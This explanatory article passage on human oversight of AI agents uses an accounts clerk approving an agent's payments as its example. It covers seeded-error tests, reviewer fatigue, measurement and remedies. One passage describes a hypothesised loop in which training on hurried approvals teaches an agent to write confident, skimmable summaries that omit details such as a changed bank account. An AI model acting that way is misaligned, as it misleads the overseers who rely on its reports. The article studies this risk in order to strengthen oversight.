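The catch rate is harder to fake, because the easiest way to catch a well-disguised error is to look for it. It also doesn't discourage caution the way California's abandoned count of driver takeovers did, as long as the company doesn't penalise reasonable rejections. But clerks might warn each other about the tests, or learn to recognise them, for example if the fake invoices always come from suppliers the company has never used.

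The company has an even stronger incentive to cheat. It could plant an obvious error, such as a £15,000 invoice for a box of paper clips, and report a catch rate of 100 per cent. An outsider should therefore choose the errors, or at least inspect them afterwards. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which calls oversight of this kind "fictional", also recommends looking at other signs, including reports of near misses, how often reviewers refer cases to someone else, and whether they were able to change outcomes. Faking all of these consistently would be difficult, though not impossible.

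### Watching the clerk

Logging every click and setting traps for employees is intrusive, and employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A clerk who expects to lose her bonus over a missed test may also become too nervous to approve anything.

The wholesaler could reduce the harm by telling clerks that tests take place, reporting results for the whole team, and deleting individual records after a short time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to trigger a break, a change of task or more training. EDPS similarly says that when an operator misses an alert and an accident follows, investigators should ask why the system allowed so many alerts to pile up, as well as why the operator didn't act. The seven missed changes of bank details show the value of this approach, since the fault lay largely in the screen.

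These protections don't remove the problem. In a team of two, everyone can work out whose results lowered the average, and an employer that promises not to use the data for discipline may change its mind. Testing seems justified for people who release large payments or screen luggage for bombs, but it would be hard to justify for someone who checks an agent's meeting reminders.

### False precision

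An oversight score of 7.3 out of 10 would look like a measurement even if the assessor had mostly guessed. Assessors also already struggle to agree on levels of autonomy, and finer scales give them more to disagree about.

The record mostly uses counts instead of scales. "Opened the invoice in 22 per cent of cases" comes from counting log entries, and two people reading the same log should get the same answer. The seeded test results should be reported as "3 of 20" rather than "15 per cent", so that readers can see how small the sample was. With a sample that small, a rise to 5 of 20 next quarter would not be good evidence of improvement.

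Some entries will be missing. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. The wholesaler could be similarly open by writing "not tested" where it has no result, which would be more informative than a confident description of the review process.

### Skill and time

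A more basic objection is that keeping records doesn't make anyone better at reviewing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small but important errors. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

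*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks that weren't designed to expose the problem, so they felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Better information may therefore not be enough, and the clerk's confidence in her reviews should count for little.

This objection is correct, but a record can at least show when the job is impossible. At 15 seconds each, the wholesaler's 240 daily requests take the clerk an hour. If a proper check takes three minutes, she would need twelve hours a day. Training would not fix that, so the company would have to hire more people, send her fewer requests or let software do some of the checking.

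It could also choose an agent that needs less review, though comparing accuracy alone may not identify one. In a comparison reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems' accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

### How agents wear down their overseers

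Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers build agents makes this problem worse over time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They share Bainbridge's worry about the loss of practice and add that newcomers may never learn the underlying job. People also take shortcuts. Research found that experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

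They also describe a possible feedback loop.

1. A tired reviewer approves requests quickly, especially when the agent's explanation reads smoothly.
2. The developer treats those approvals as evidence of success and uses them to train or evaluate the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
4. Reviewers find even less reason to look closely.

For example, a summary that leaves out a change of bank details might win approval more often than one that mentions it. Training on approvals would then favour the omission, though nobody intended it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on flattery by chatbots and on overreliance to support the individual steps, but they don't demonstrate the whole loop in a working agent. The loop also depends on developers training on approvals, and some now rely more on feedback from other AI models.

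They propose remedies in six groups, for both developers and the organisations that use agents. The examples for the clerk are illustrations.

| Remedy | What it involves | What it could mean for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The reviewer has to think before approving | She records her own view of a large payment before seeing the agent's |
| Better choice of decisions | People review only what needs judgement, with related actions grouped together | She sees all of a supplier's payments at once |
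| Monitoring | Planted errors, and checks for falling review times | A missed test leads to a break or more training |
| Training | Regular practice without AI | She processes invoices by hand one day a month |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and changes of task | She reviews payments for an hour, then does other work |
| Role design | Suitable expertise, no conflict of interest and no volume targets | Her bonus doesn't depend on how many invoices she clears |

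These remedies can conflict. Asking the clerk to write down her own view of all 240 requests would exhaust her, so the company would have to reduce the number of requests first. An automatic check could compare each account number with the one on the original contract and send her only the mismatches, since the comparison requires no judgement. Users may also resist the remedies, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

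Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs may not solve the problem, as some expect, because explanations can be wrong and can themselves encourage people to agree. They also doubt others' expectation that improvements in AI alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They say this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences won't help if users prefer agents that lull them into approving.

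They would let approvals shape training only if someone audits those approvals against an independent measure of how well people oversee the agent. Seeded tests, which plant errors for reviewers to catch, could supply that measure. A developer could then leave out approvals from reviewers who regularly let the planted errors through.
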